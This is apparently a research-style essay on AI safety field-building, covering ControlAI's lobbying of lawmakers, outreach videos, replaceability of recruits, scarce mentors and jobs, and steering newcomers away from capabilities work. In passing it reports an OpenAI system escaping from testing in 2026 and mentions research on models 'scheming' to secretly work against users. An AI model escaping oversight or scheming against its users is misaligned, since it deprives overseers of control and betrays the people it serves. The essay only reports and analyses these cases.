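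Some people signed without a meeting, so this doesn't show that ControlAI persuaded three quarters of those it briefed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts the success rate at about 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met. The analysis comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, a connection they disclose.

Signing is also a small action. A commenter on Alfour's essay counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112 signatories. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found one who had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence, though he did not seem to treat it as a priority. The others had talked about deepfakes or data centres, or had said nothing about AI. By this account, the campaign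 had got many politicians to the fourth step with little sign that they had taken the second.

Later events make the campaign look better. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, put forward an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter appeared at about the time of Coxon's resignation, so publicity from the resignation may have won some signatures. It can't explain Sobel's involvement, because he had been drafting laws on the subject for at least six months by then.

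American lawmakers may depend less on such briefings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a discussion in the House of Representatives, with company executives and academics, that quickly turned to whether AI could dwarf every other challenge facing the country. These members understood a good deal, but someone still had to meet with them. According to the CeSIA essay, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023, and about three push hard for safety even when doing so hurts them or leaves them isolated.

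Frightening news about AI doesn't reliably lead officials to look further into its risks. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. CeSIA's head found it easier to discuss cyberattacks with ministers' advisers after that, but the advisers went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. When one of OpenAI's systems escaped from testing that July, Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, said she could not believe how far she had to scroll to find reports of it (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A peer with no interest in AI very likely missed the story altogether.

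### Outside the English-speaking centres

The CeSIA essay reports that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. It estimates that perhaps five people in all of France meet policymakers and journalists to discuss catastrophic risk. Colleagues often say that an institution is "already covered", which can mean that one person gave one talk there in 2023.

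CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on governing AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Exact-word searches miss other phrasings of the same idea, and a reader who went through the submissions found that about 7% raised something like loss of control. But the submissions came from organisations that cared enough about AI to write to the UN.

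Some officials abroad have heard the argument and dislike where it comes from. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, said after a summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles think it impolite to talk about very powerful AI because they see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. More American news coverage would do little to change that. A local advocate might help, and Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi using a report. ControlAI has one staff member in Germany and one in Canada. Together they increased the number of lawmakers they had briefed from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

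All of this concerns officials. A physics student in Jakarta can read the same headlines about AI risk as one in Boston, but she probably has no campus group to join afterwards. Fewer students like her probably go on to enter the field, though nobody seems to have counted them.

### Videos and meetings

Videos reach people who will never meet an adviser, but few viewers act on them. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, written in 2025 by a maker of such videos, compares two that promoted ControlAI's tool for emailing politicians. The small YouTube channel Siliconversations made one in May 2025 about how sending an email takes 17 seconds. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. The other, a polished animation, had 1.4 million views and apparently led to far fewer emails, or less than one for every 700 views. The first video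 probably did better because it was only about sending the email.

Even 2.5% is too high an estimate of the share of viewers who acted, because one person can send several emails. Andrea reports that about 30,000 people have sent some 160,000 messages through ControlAI's tools, or roughly five each. If Siliconversations viewers also averaged five each, about 400 people acted, or one for every 200 views. The task took 17 seconds, so the share of viewers who change careers must be far smaller.

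The emails directly persuade few politicians. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000, and lgonza estimates that these directly won between 5 and 10 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings. The emails may help more indirectly. García Martínez found that meetings became easier to get once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, partly because colleagues made introductions and partly because constituents kept writing.

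Meetings take a lot of staff time, however. ControlAI's three parliamentary advisers won about 31 supporters each per year, so each supporter took a little under two weeks of an adviser's work. That much work is worthwhile for a legislator but far too much for a random YouTube viewer. Advisers and briefings make sense for people with unusual influence or skills, and videos make sense for finding some of those people.

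Videos have occasionally brought people into the field. For *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin and Abramovitch asked people to name AI safety communicators. Nearly everyone named Robert Miles first, and a few said they owed their careers at least partly to his videos. Their cost-effectiveness estimate therefore gives his audience extra weight. A commenter objected that Miles came to mind mainly because he was the earliest. When he started, about ten years ago, a curious viewer had few other ways to discover the field. Today, people who watch such videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, so a new one may mostly reach an audience that the others already have.

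### Are the people who remain the hardest to persuade?

After more than three years of headlines, anyone likely to respond may already have done so, which would leave only people who have heard the warning and not acted on it. The officials in Delhi fit this description, as do the voters who think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher. A commenter on Alfour's essay argued similarly that many important people seemed to have read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that things would look very different if it had persuaded a decent share of them.

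The objection is a good reason not to repeat the same warning to people who have rejected it. It is much weaker for a researcher who can't find a suitable project or a politician who has never heard the argument. ControlAI's record with lawmakers is some evidence for this. About one in three of those it briefed had backed its campaign by May 2025, and about one in two a year later. If the campaign had won over the most sympathetic lawmakers first, the rate should have fallen. But lawmakers briefed later could see that their colleagues had signed, which may have hidden a decline in sympathy.

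The rate also covers only those who agreed to a meeting. By May 2026 ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings across all the United Kingdom's legislatures, while the House of Commons alone has 650 members. The rest may not have replied because they were hostile or because they had too much email.

ControlAI could probably use its own records to find out why some politicians haven't replied, because García Martínez keeps writing to people who ignore her first emails. If politicians who agreed to meet after the fifth email backed the campaign as often as those who agreed after the first, most of those who still haven't answered are probably just busy. If the late ones backed it much less often, the people who never reply are likely to be even harder to persuade.

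## Do extra entrants add anything if jobs and mentors are scarce?

Outreach can still find people whom the news misses, but they also need somewhere to work. Suppose a campus group persuades a student to enter AI safety, which she would never otherwise have considered, and she gets a research job. If 300 other people applied and the runner-up was about as good, she has displaced someone who would have done much the same work, and the field has no more researchers than it would have had without her.

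A placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have come without the outreach and nobody equally good would have filled the post. The audit of 17 talent programmes found no published evidence on the second condition. Publicity can undermine both conditions, because people who arrive without outreach also compete for the posts that outreach recruits want. Even if outreach still brings in as many extra people as before, the field could gain less from them.

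It is an old argument in careers advice that taking a job adds little if someone else would have filled it. 80,000 Hours wrote *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) partly to apologise for overstating this argument, which it feared had put people off useful jobs. Without an extra applicant, the employer might find nobody else, or only somebody much worse, and whoever would have been hired instead can do something useful elsewhere.

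### A worked example

Let w be the value of the recruit's work in the post, and p the chance that someone else would have filled it. Let r be the value of that other person's work in the post, and d the value to the field of whatever they do instead. The recruit then adds:

w − p·(r − d)

An entrant who takes a job adds the full value of her work if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If the runner-up would have taken it, she adds only the difference between the value of her work and the runner-up's, plus the value of whatever the runner-up does instead.

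The table uses invented numbers. The recruit's work is worth 100 in either post. The runner-up's work would be worth 90 in the junior research post and 60 in the senior operations post. For now, d is zero.

| Chance that someone else would fill the post | Recruit adds, junior research post | Recruit adds, senior operations post |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 55 | 70 |
| 90% | 19 | 46 |
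| 100% | 10 | 40 |

The recruit adds 10 in the junior post if someone else is certain to fill it, and 70 in the senior post if there is an even chance that nobody else will. Crowding also reduces the recruit's value by a larger proportion in the junior post. When the chance that someone else will fill the post rises from 90% to 100%, the recruit's value falls by almost half in the junior post, compared with about an eighth in the senior one.

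The runner-up probably won't give up, though. She may take another job that would have gone to a third person, who then has to look elsewhere. *Replaceability with differing priorities* follows such chains and argues for giving less weight to the later displacements, since displaced people may end up working on causes you care less about.

A recruit's effect on the size of the field depends mostly on how the chain of displacement ends. If the last person displaced leaves the field, the recruit has only replaced its weakest entrant. If that person fills a post that would have stood empty, or one created for her, the field grows by one, even though the recruit took a post that others wanted.

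### The queue for junior research posts

In April 2026, a field-builder who reviewed the evidence on hiring estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, according to 80,000 Hours.

If the field employs two to three thousand people and keeps growing by about half each year, it will create 1,000 to 1,500 jobs in a year, not all in research. That is too few for everyone finishing a fellowship. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since some people do several fellowships in a row and others go back to university. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is more prestigious than most programmes and those alumni faced less competition.

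Few advertised jobs are aimed at beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight organisations were advertising on 17 June. About four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, and many of the other titles didn't indicate seniority. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, by someone who spent about seven months of 2025 applying for jobs and fellowships, describes applicant numbers rising at a "preposterous rate" and entry-level jobs that are very hard for beginners to get.

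A shortage of mentors explains much of this. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can only mentor a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. An extra junior recruit doesn't relieve this shortage, and may take up mentoring time that would have gone to someone else.

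In a forum discussion about effective altruism, one critic called AI safety "hypercompetitive" and thought that one more applicant adds very little. The critic also finds the case for an AI catastrophe highly speculative, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on that view. Another participant replied that advice to avoid AI safety because it is full may soon become unreliable, since the whole job market is likely to change in the next few years.

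The number of applications is weak evidence either way, because it may reflect the market for AI jobs in general more than AI safety in particular. Someone who briefly ran an AI start-up reported more than 300 applicants for each job, although the company had never advertised any.

There is also better evidence that fewer of the people in the queue are suitable than it seems. According to the April review, many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. A selector for ML4Good's bootcamps described a round in which only 15 applicants passed the bar for 25 places, so one more who passed would have displaced nobody. But if the number of mentors is the limit later on, filling the spare places would only leave more people queuing for jobs after the fellowship.

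### How much better is the best candidate?

A large applicant pool doesn't necessarily make the best applicant easy to replace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates applicants under two assumptions about how ability at a job is distributed. It might be normally distributed, roughly like height, so that nobody is ten times better than anybody else. Or it might be log-normally distributed, more like academic citations, where most people have few and a handful have thousands.

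If applicants' ability is normally distributed, the gap between the best two shrinks as more people apply, levelling out at around 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normally distributed, the gap grows, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional. 80,000 Hours isn't sure which is more realistic, but suspects that performance varies a lot among the best people in difficult, creative work such as research.

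Most of the people whom outreach recruits won't be the best applicant for a job. Suppose an organisation is hiring one person, and outreach adds someone of random ability to the pool. She matters only if she is the best applicant, and what she then adds is her lead over the runner-up. Her chance of being the best is 1 in 100 in a pool of 100 and 1 in 1,000 in a pool of 1,000. If ability follows a standard log-normal curve, the gap between the top two is about two thirds larger in the bigger pool, so an extra applicant is worth about a sixth as much there as in the smaller one. If ability follows a normal curve, she is worth about a twelfth as much. 80,000 Hours suggests that the thousandth applicant could be almost as useful as the hundredth, but that would require far more extreme differences in ability.

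The number of places matters too. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. So a fellowship that admits dozens of people loses little when one of the last people it picked drops out, but an organisation hiring one chief of staff may lose a lot if its first choice does.

Employers do report gaps between their first- and second-choice candidates. In an older survey of leaders in effective altruism, the median respondent valued their first choice over their second by $50,000 for a junior job and $225,000 for a senior one. A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism couldn't remember the top two candidates ever being indistinguishable, and said the gap was sometimes so wide that the organisation hired nobody.

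Another participant in that discussion thought such estimates were far too high, especially for junior posts, and wanted an outside firm to check them. This may be right, because ratings of applicants predict later performance poorly, as MATS found with its own fellows, so some of the gap employers see must be error. When 80,000 Hours added errors of judgement to its model, the differences shrank. But an employer who leaves a job empty is at least acting on the belief that the runner-up wasn't good enough.

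### Posts that are hard to fill

Employers mostly report trouble hiring management and operations staff. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations described whom they struggled to hire, including chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI safety. In two employer surveys used in 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, were the hardest to fill. While IAPS was receiving thousands of applications for its fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people for a job helping to run the programme.

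People who run talent programmes made a similar comparison in April 2026:

| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | about 20 | about 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | about 300 |
| People already doing the work | a few thousand | a few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a typical post | dozens | often 0 to 5 |

They were announcing a new programme for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in finding a shortage. The number of fellows is weak evidence of one. There are about seven times as many research fellows as other fellows, but there are also far more researchers, so the other fellows may be no scarcer relative to the work they are meant to do. The last row is more convincing, because it shows that posts outside research often attract hundreds of applicants too, but almost none of the applicants meet the requirements.

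Those requirements include strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which few experienced managers have. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who found entering the field the most complicated career change they had ever made. If organisations are short of senior staff and senior people can't get in, part of the shortage may come from how organisations hire. But organisations have reasons for these requirements. According to 80,000 Hours, a chief operating officer must make decisions that depend on the organisation's view of AI, such as how to budget if AI advances very fast. Payroll depends less on that view, and organisations can more easily hire accountants or lawyers from outside the field.

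A post may still be filled when there are no outside candidates, because many organisations promote their own junior staff instead. In the worked example, p may therefore be fairly high even for a senior post. But if the junior isn't ready, r is low, and an outside recruit would still add a good deal.

Outreach can help here without training people for years. Several leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough background for many jobs, though not for technical research. But a course wouldn't make such a person a seasoned manager. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on a separate set of interviews, reports that the main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk.

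Nearly all this evidence comes from employers describing their own difficulties, and better evidence would be easy to collect. The auditor of the talent programmes suggested looking at how long jobs stay open, how often organisations readvertise them, and how many people apply for each kind of job. Better still, someone could ask hiring managers, on the day they make an appointment, who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done without the person hired. 80,000 Hours has come closest to this, by reporting 15 headhunting placements in which the employer hired somebody it wasn't otherwise considering, but we still don't know how good the employer's other candidates were.

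### What the field's leaders said in February 2026

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of people who work on catastrophic risks, the organisers surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. They reported broad agreement that a lack of talent, rather than money, limits AI safety. This seems to contradict the critics who think there are too many applicants.

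But the agreement came from memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, and the report doesn't say how many attendees shared the view. The survey results also weigh against prioritising junior researchers. Respondents could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14, below advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies. One respondent wanted field-building to concentrate on experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and complained that most fellowships work as internship programmes for AI companies.

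So the leaders can be right about a shortage of talent even when a graduate with good programming skills gets forty rejections. But the leaders were not a neutral sample. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and guessed that this outlook represents about 30% of thinking on these risks. An organiser agreed that the event selected for such views, but thought the commenter overstated the reading list's influence on the answers. Many attendees presumably also run organisations that are hiring, and would benefit from more candidates whether or not the field as a whole needs them.

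### Will there be more posts?

Displacement is worst when the number of jobs is fixed, which isn't the case in AI safety. MATS plans to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time positions within a year, according to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*. 80,000 Hours knows of another non-profit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80.

Much more money may become available for AI safety jobs. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, annual giving would be nearly $40 billion. By early September 2026, Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Only part of this money would go to AI safety, since Coefficient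 Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, but even a small part would pay for many new jobs. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that good people and projects will then be scarcer than money, and that recruitment should begin now because it takes time.

This is a strong reason not to assume that today's queue will last, but money can't quickly produce experienced mentors or managers, and distributing it takes people too. One former grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. They already leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time. A new organisation needs a founder and a grantmaker before it can hire a junior researcher. Recruiting one capable founder could therefore create jobs for several people now in the queue, whereas recruiting another junior researcher would lengthen it.

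### Entrants whom AI overtakes

Queuing makes sense only if organisations will keep wanting junior researchers. The commenter who guessed that half of new entrants will never catch up with AI at research would therefore already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment, because people at those stages have the furthest to go before they can contribute.

In late 2025, the hiring managers whom MATS Research interviewed expected something similar. They thought organisations would need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI tools because they noticed when a program was badly designed, while juniors often accepted the bad design and left code that someone had to rewrite. AI has since improved so much that the shorter end of that range looks more likely.

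Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to the commenter that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research. He thinks most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the danger, and that building tools to help countries or companies coordinate also matters. He added that recruitment attracts very clever people who will use AI to improve their own work, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful.

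The commenter accepted that his argument applies much less to policy and communications. But he thought people who can't contribute to research would still struggle, because mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them. Habryka doubted this, since a person can write for the public or talk to policymakers without a research mentor. Habryka seems right about that, but many organisations still use research fellowships to decide whom to trust, so a newcomer who can't do research may find it harder to get a first job of any kind.

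Habryka's claim about where the field's impact comes from is harder to assess. He also thinks most current alignment work is useless, as he thinks most work in any field is, but he said his answer didn't depend on this. His reply will be less reassuring to someone who expects technical research to prevent a catastrophe. For that person, the value of a new researcher depends heavily on timing.

The commenter's forecast was about 2028. The median leader in the February survey, however, gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those jobs include physical work, and one respondent would have named a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Suppose someone starts in January 2027 and becomes useful after a year. If AI overtakes her at the end of 2028, she gets one useful year of research. If it does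 so at the end of 2031, she gets four. Either could be worth the cost of a course, unless she spends those years waiting for a job or mentor.

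## Does a crowd of newcomers make it more valuable to steer them?

Recruiting another junior researcher may add little when many people are already competing for jobs, but those people still have to choose what to work on. One of them might spend five years on a problem that matters, on one that doesn't, or on making AI more powerful. If publicity brings in many people who haven't yet made that choice, guiding them could become more valuable even as recruiting more people becomes less valuable.

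### The argument from 2023

The mid-2023 post that urged the field to build relationships with powerful newcomers made an early version of this argument. Its author pointed out that a year earlier, anyone who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI takeover had probably dealt with effective altruists or read LessWrong. Then, within about three months, the publicity of 2023 drew in governments, academics and journalists, who could do things the field could not, such as pass laws or pay for research institutes.

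The author expected the newcomers' first choices to shape their later ones, since a laboratory's research plan is easier to influence when it is new than years later. The older community might also be at the height of its influence, because the author expected people with more recognised credentials to replace it soon as the authority on AI risk. The author therefore thought some of its members should give up part of their own research to explain the subject to the newcomers and get to know them.

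The author was right that the newcomers would be powerful, but some of them did not want guidance. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and opponents of data centres were leading a populist backlash against the industry.

First choices have mattered less than the author expected, at least in government. President Biden's executive order is no longer in force, and the concern about catastrophe that governments expressed at Bletchley Park had fallen out of favour by the Delhi summit. But the institute that the British government set up in 2023 still studies AI safety, and MATS lists members of the institute's staff as mentors for its fellows.

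The older community's influence has lasted longer than the author feared. Its share of the public conversation has fallen, but it still pays for much of the field and trains many of the people in it. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to groups working on the effects of very powerful AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher from that community, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026, Sanders went to Berkeley to meet Yudkowsky and Soares. The community could still steer newcomers after 2023, so doing it quickly was less urgent than the post suggested.

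### What steering consists of

A course steers people by what it has them read, and a mentor mostly by influencing which problem they work on. MATS fellows apply to work with particular mentors, so the mentors' interests largely determine what the fellows study. Introductions can matter as much. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that older students at Harvard kept pushing him to apply for things. He thinks this made him much more likely to attend a research bootcamp, which introduced him to people in the field. Online forums also steer people, through which arguments users reward and which ones moderators remove.

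In the earlier formula, the steering effect grows with the number of entrants only if each still gets as much help. But mentoring isn't easy to expand, and a programme that can mentor only 100 people will mentor 100 whether 300 or 3,000 apply. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, and gives every fellow a research manager, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The stipend and computing alone cost roughly fifty times what BlueDot spent on each student in 2022.

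According to Transformer, applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Having that many applicants lets a programme choose better people, but choosing people is different from steering them. A reading list or a forum rule can reach every newcomer with almost no extra work, but it probably changes each person much less than a good mentor would. So an influx of newcomers most increases the value of the kinds of steering that have the weakest effect on each person.

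Willing mentors may be less scarce than this suggests, since MATS accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in the winter of 2025–26. But many of those it rejected may not have been good enough, and a bad mentor can waste a newcomer's year.

### How LessWrong handled its newcomers

LessWrong was dealing with an influx of newcomers in April 2023, a couple of months before the post about powerful newcomers appeared. Its traffic had doubled in a year, and the moderators found that more of the new users wanted to talk about AI without caring much for the site's habits of reasoning. The moderators announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that people would need a minimum score from other users before they could vote, and that moderators would have to approve new users' comments before anyone else saw them.

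One moderator explained the reasoning in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023). He graded contributions from level 0, spam, to level 7, the work of the very best researchers. The site had until then accepted anything from level 2 up, meaning writing that was reasonably clear or at least earnest. He wanted to raise the bar to between 2.5 and 4, and a bar at level 4 would exclude beginners' questions.

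He thought moderators' standards should depend on how many people were arriving. Stricter moderators admit fewer bad posts but reject more good ones. Suppose they admit one in ten weak posts. If newcomers send 20 weak posts a week, two get through, and the regulars can answer them or vote them down. If newcomers send 1,000, a hundred get through, and the regulars may leave. He concluded that it could be right to turn away some good people when many newcomers arrive at once.

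He also feared that the new arrivals suited the site less well than earlier ones. When LessWrong was obscure, people usually found it through related blogs or AI research, so they tended to have something in common with its users. People who came because AI was in the news had not been selected in this way. If he was right, publicity increased the number of newcomers but lowered the share who would have fitted in without help.

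The moderators did offer some guidance, suggesting that someone whose post about AI fell short should read for about 16 hours, spend four more on a single unanswered question and then write again. For a while one moderator wanted to reject nearly all beginners' material, but he didn't feel good about shutting them out completely and preferred to send them to threads for introductory questions. The moderators also began to publish what they rejected, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes, so that anyone could check whether they were rejecting people merely for disagreeing. They acknowledged that turning away criticism creates an obvious risk of groupthink.

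Most of this was selection. A higher bar protects the conversation among existing users, which may be valuable, but it doesn't help someone who leaves after a rejection to think better. One new user called the early downvotes and criticism jarring and would have preferred a clear rejection with friendly advice. To find out whether the advice worked, LessWrong could check how many of the people it rejected in spring 2023 later wrote something it accepted, and whether those who had received a detailed explanation did so more often.

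### Was the field unprepared?

Later in 2023, a LessWrong user asked why the alignment community had been so unprepared for the world's attention. Some replies rejected the premise. One pointed to the signatories of the extinction statement, the sympathetic newspaper coverage and the millions in British government funding for safety research, and credited twenty years of groundwork for them.

Others had prepared. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had expected a flood of interest in 2022 and cut back his technical work to write introductions to the subject. A volunteer team had spent two and a half years building a website that answers basic questions about AI safety. The user who started the discussion knew of neither effort, so part of the problem may have been that the field publicized its work poorly, even to its own followers.

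Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had also expected alignment to become a mainstream subject, and thought the quality of discussion would then fall. He planned to advise small groups and people making important decisions. But he had expected opinion to shift gradually, and the field's requests to grow as more people agreed, so the speed of the change surprised him. With more warning, he would have wanted the field to have bigger requests ready.

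Steering newcomers is hard to arrange at short notice, because somebody has to write a course, recruit mentors or work out a policy request before they arrive. It is easy in hindsight to blame people for not preparing. The field was tiny before 2023, and one participant doubted that computer scientists with no gift for publicity should have dropped their research to plan a media campaign. The volunteer who described the website was more critical, and said that people who thought about AI risk had sometimes discouraged others from broad outreach.

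### Safety or capabilities?

The most consequential choice a newcomer makes may be whether to work on AI safety or on capabilities. MATS has eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Whether that ratio is good enough depends on how many additional capabilities researchers would cancel out the benefit of one additional safety researcher. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, guessed about 100, or possibly 10, in the 2026 discussion of Bergal's post. In 2023 he had put the number at five to ten, partly because most capabilities researchers did things like image generation that had little to do with catastrophe.

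Another participant in that discussion gave an invented example that helps explain why the number might be well above one. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. Capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%, so the ratio between them falls from ten to seven. The example assumes that only the ratio matters. If some safety problems simply take years to solve, faster progress on capabilities does harm that extra safety researchers can't make up for.

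The eight-to-one ratio is uncertain. In MATS's 2024 survey, alignment jobs outnumbered capabilities jobs by about 35 to one. Alumni who had gone into capabilities may have been less likely to answer a safety programme's survey, or some may have moved into that work later. It is also debatable which jobs count as capabilities work. Of the three alumni MATS later listed under capabilities, one was on the Anthropic team that does the initial training of its models, and another described their work as "AI safety-boosting startups".

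A bigger disagreement is over how to classify alignment work that makes today's models reliable enough to sell. One participant argued that if such work won't help control much more powerful systems, it may mainly speed up AI and belongs under capabilities. The table shows how the results for 90 alumni change if half of those in safety jobs are counted under capabilities for this reason. Each result is the number of safety researchers the programme has in effect added, after subtracting the harm from capabilities work.

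| Capabilities researchers that one safety researcher makes up for | 80 in safety, 10 in capabilities | 40 in safety, 50 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.9 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 79 | 35 |
| 1 | 70 | −10 |

By MATS's count, the programme does harm only if one capabilities researcher undoes the work of more than eight safety researchers. The result in the table is negative only if you reclassify half the safety jobs and also reject both of Kidd's estimates. MATS's 2025 survey can't show how many jobs are open to dispute, because its categories must overlap almost completely. Of 18 respondents from one recent round, MATS counts 94% as working at safety organisations and 100% as working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models.

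Counting capabilities researchers also assumes that each has the same effect. One graduate who founds a successful AI company could speed up AI more than a hundred who join one. In late 2025, participants in a debate about MATS discussed start-ups that sell AI companies simulated tasks for training their models. MATS's side knew of only two that had come out of AI safety. Oliver Habryka agreed, but pointed out that this business had only just become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow within a year or two.

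### Did earlier field-building help to create the companies?

Critics say that efforts to interest people in existential risk led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, the worst failure to steer newcomers may already have happened. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the situation to finding that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

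Bergal doubts that AI sped up enough to take away much useful time, and thinks critics must also count the wider movement's benefits. Habryka agreed more with the critics, calling it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect has been bad. But he thinks the benefits may be larger, because people in the field have long worried publicly about AI for altruistic reasons, and the field is one of the few places people turn to when working out what to do about it.

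Neither of them can show what would have happened without the movement, and both have spent years helping to build it. Their case also depends on the movement's advice being good, because if many people now look to it for answers, that is very valuable only when the answers are right and may otherwise be harmful.

Habryka's more useful point for outreach today is that some field-building undermines what other field-building achieves. He says he can usually tell which is which in advance by looking at what people will have an incentive to do once a programme has placed them, though he warns that no single sentence captures his judgement. He expects harm if a programme mostly moves people into jobs where they gain by building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, and good if their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening and to be accurate about it.

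A fellowship that mostly supplies staff to AI companies would fail this test, even if Kidd counted all its graduates as successes. Training for journalists would probably pass. Government placements are harder to judge, because an official who rises high enough to write AI regulations has become personally more powerful. A strict application of the test would count against placing such people, although the 2023 post described officials as among the newcomers most worth helping.

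Habryka's test is about jobs, but programmes can also consider character. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash complains about three people who left an organisation backed by safety funders to do work that speeds up AI. casebash argues that such moves damage trust and weaken the case for funding their former employer, and that organisations should hire more carefully. MATS has tried something similar by paying less than an industry internship and asking applicants demanding questions about AI safety. Such screening risks selecting only people who already think as the organisation does.

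### What if the guides are wrong?

A mentor who misjudges what matters will pass the mistake on to everyone who follows their advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten lines of research, only one will work, and 100 newcomers each choose at random. About ten of them will pick the right one. If all 100 instead follow a single mentor who has a 30% chance of being right, the average triples to 30, but there is a 70% chance that none of them work on the right line, which leaves the field worse off than if they had chosen at random.

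Something like this may have happened with mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. One MATS fellow recalls that between a third and half of the projects in the winter of 2023–24 were in this area, and thinks the field would be worse off now if that had continued. MATS later moved away from it. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability work in late 2025. The research may still prove useful, but it was probably popular in large part because of who was offering money and supervision.

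MATS tries to limit this by choosing mentors who disagree with one another. A month into the main part of the programme, fellows have had to write a plan explaining which danger they are addressing and how their project would help. Several have switched mentors when their interests changed. These measures are a good safeguard against a single bad mentor, but a weaker one if all the mentors come from the same circle.

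In a survey around 2024 about the AI safety community's biggest mistakes, 17 prominent people in the field complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Specialists in language processing say that newcomers to interpretability ignore established academic work and reinvent its methods. In 2025, another group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI model secretly works against its users, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who taught sign language to apes fifty years ago and saw what they hoped to see. The researchers took scheming seriously, but worried that much of the evidence came from a small group of friends and colleagues who already expected to find it.

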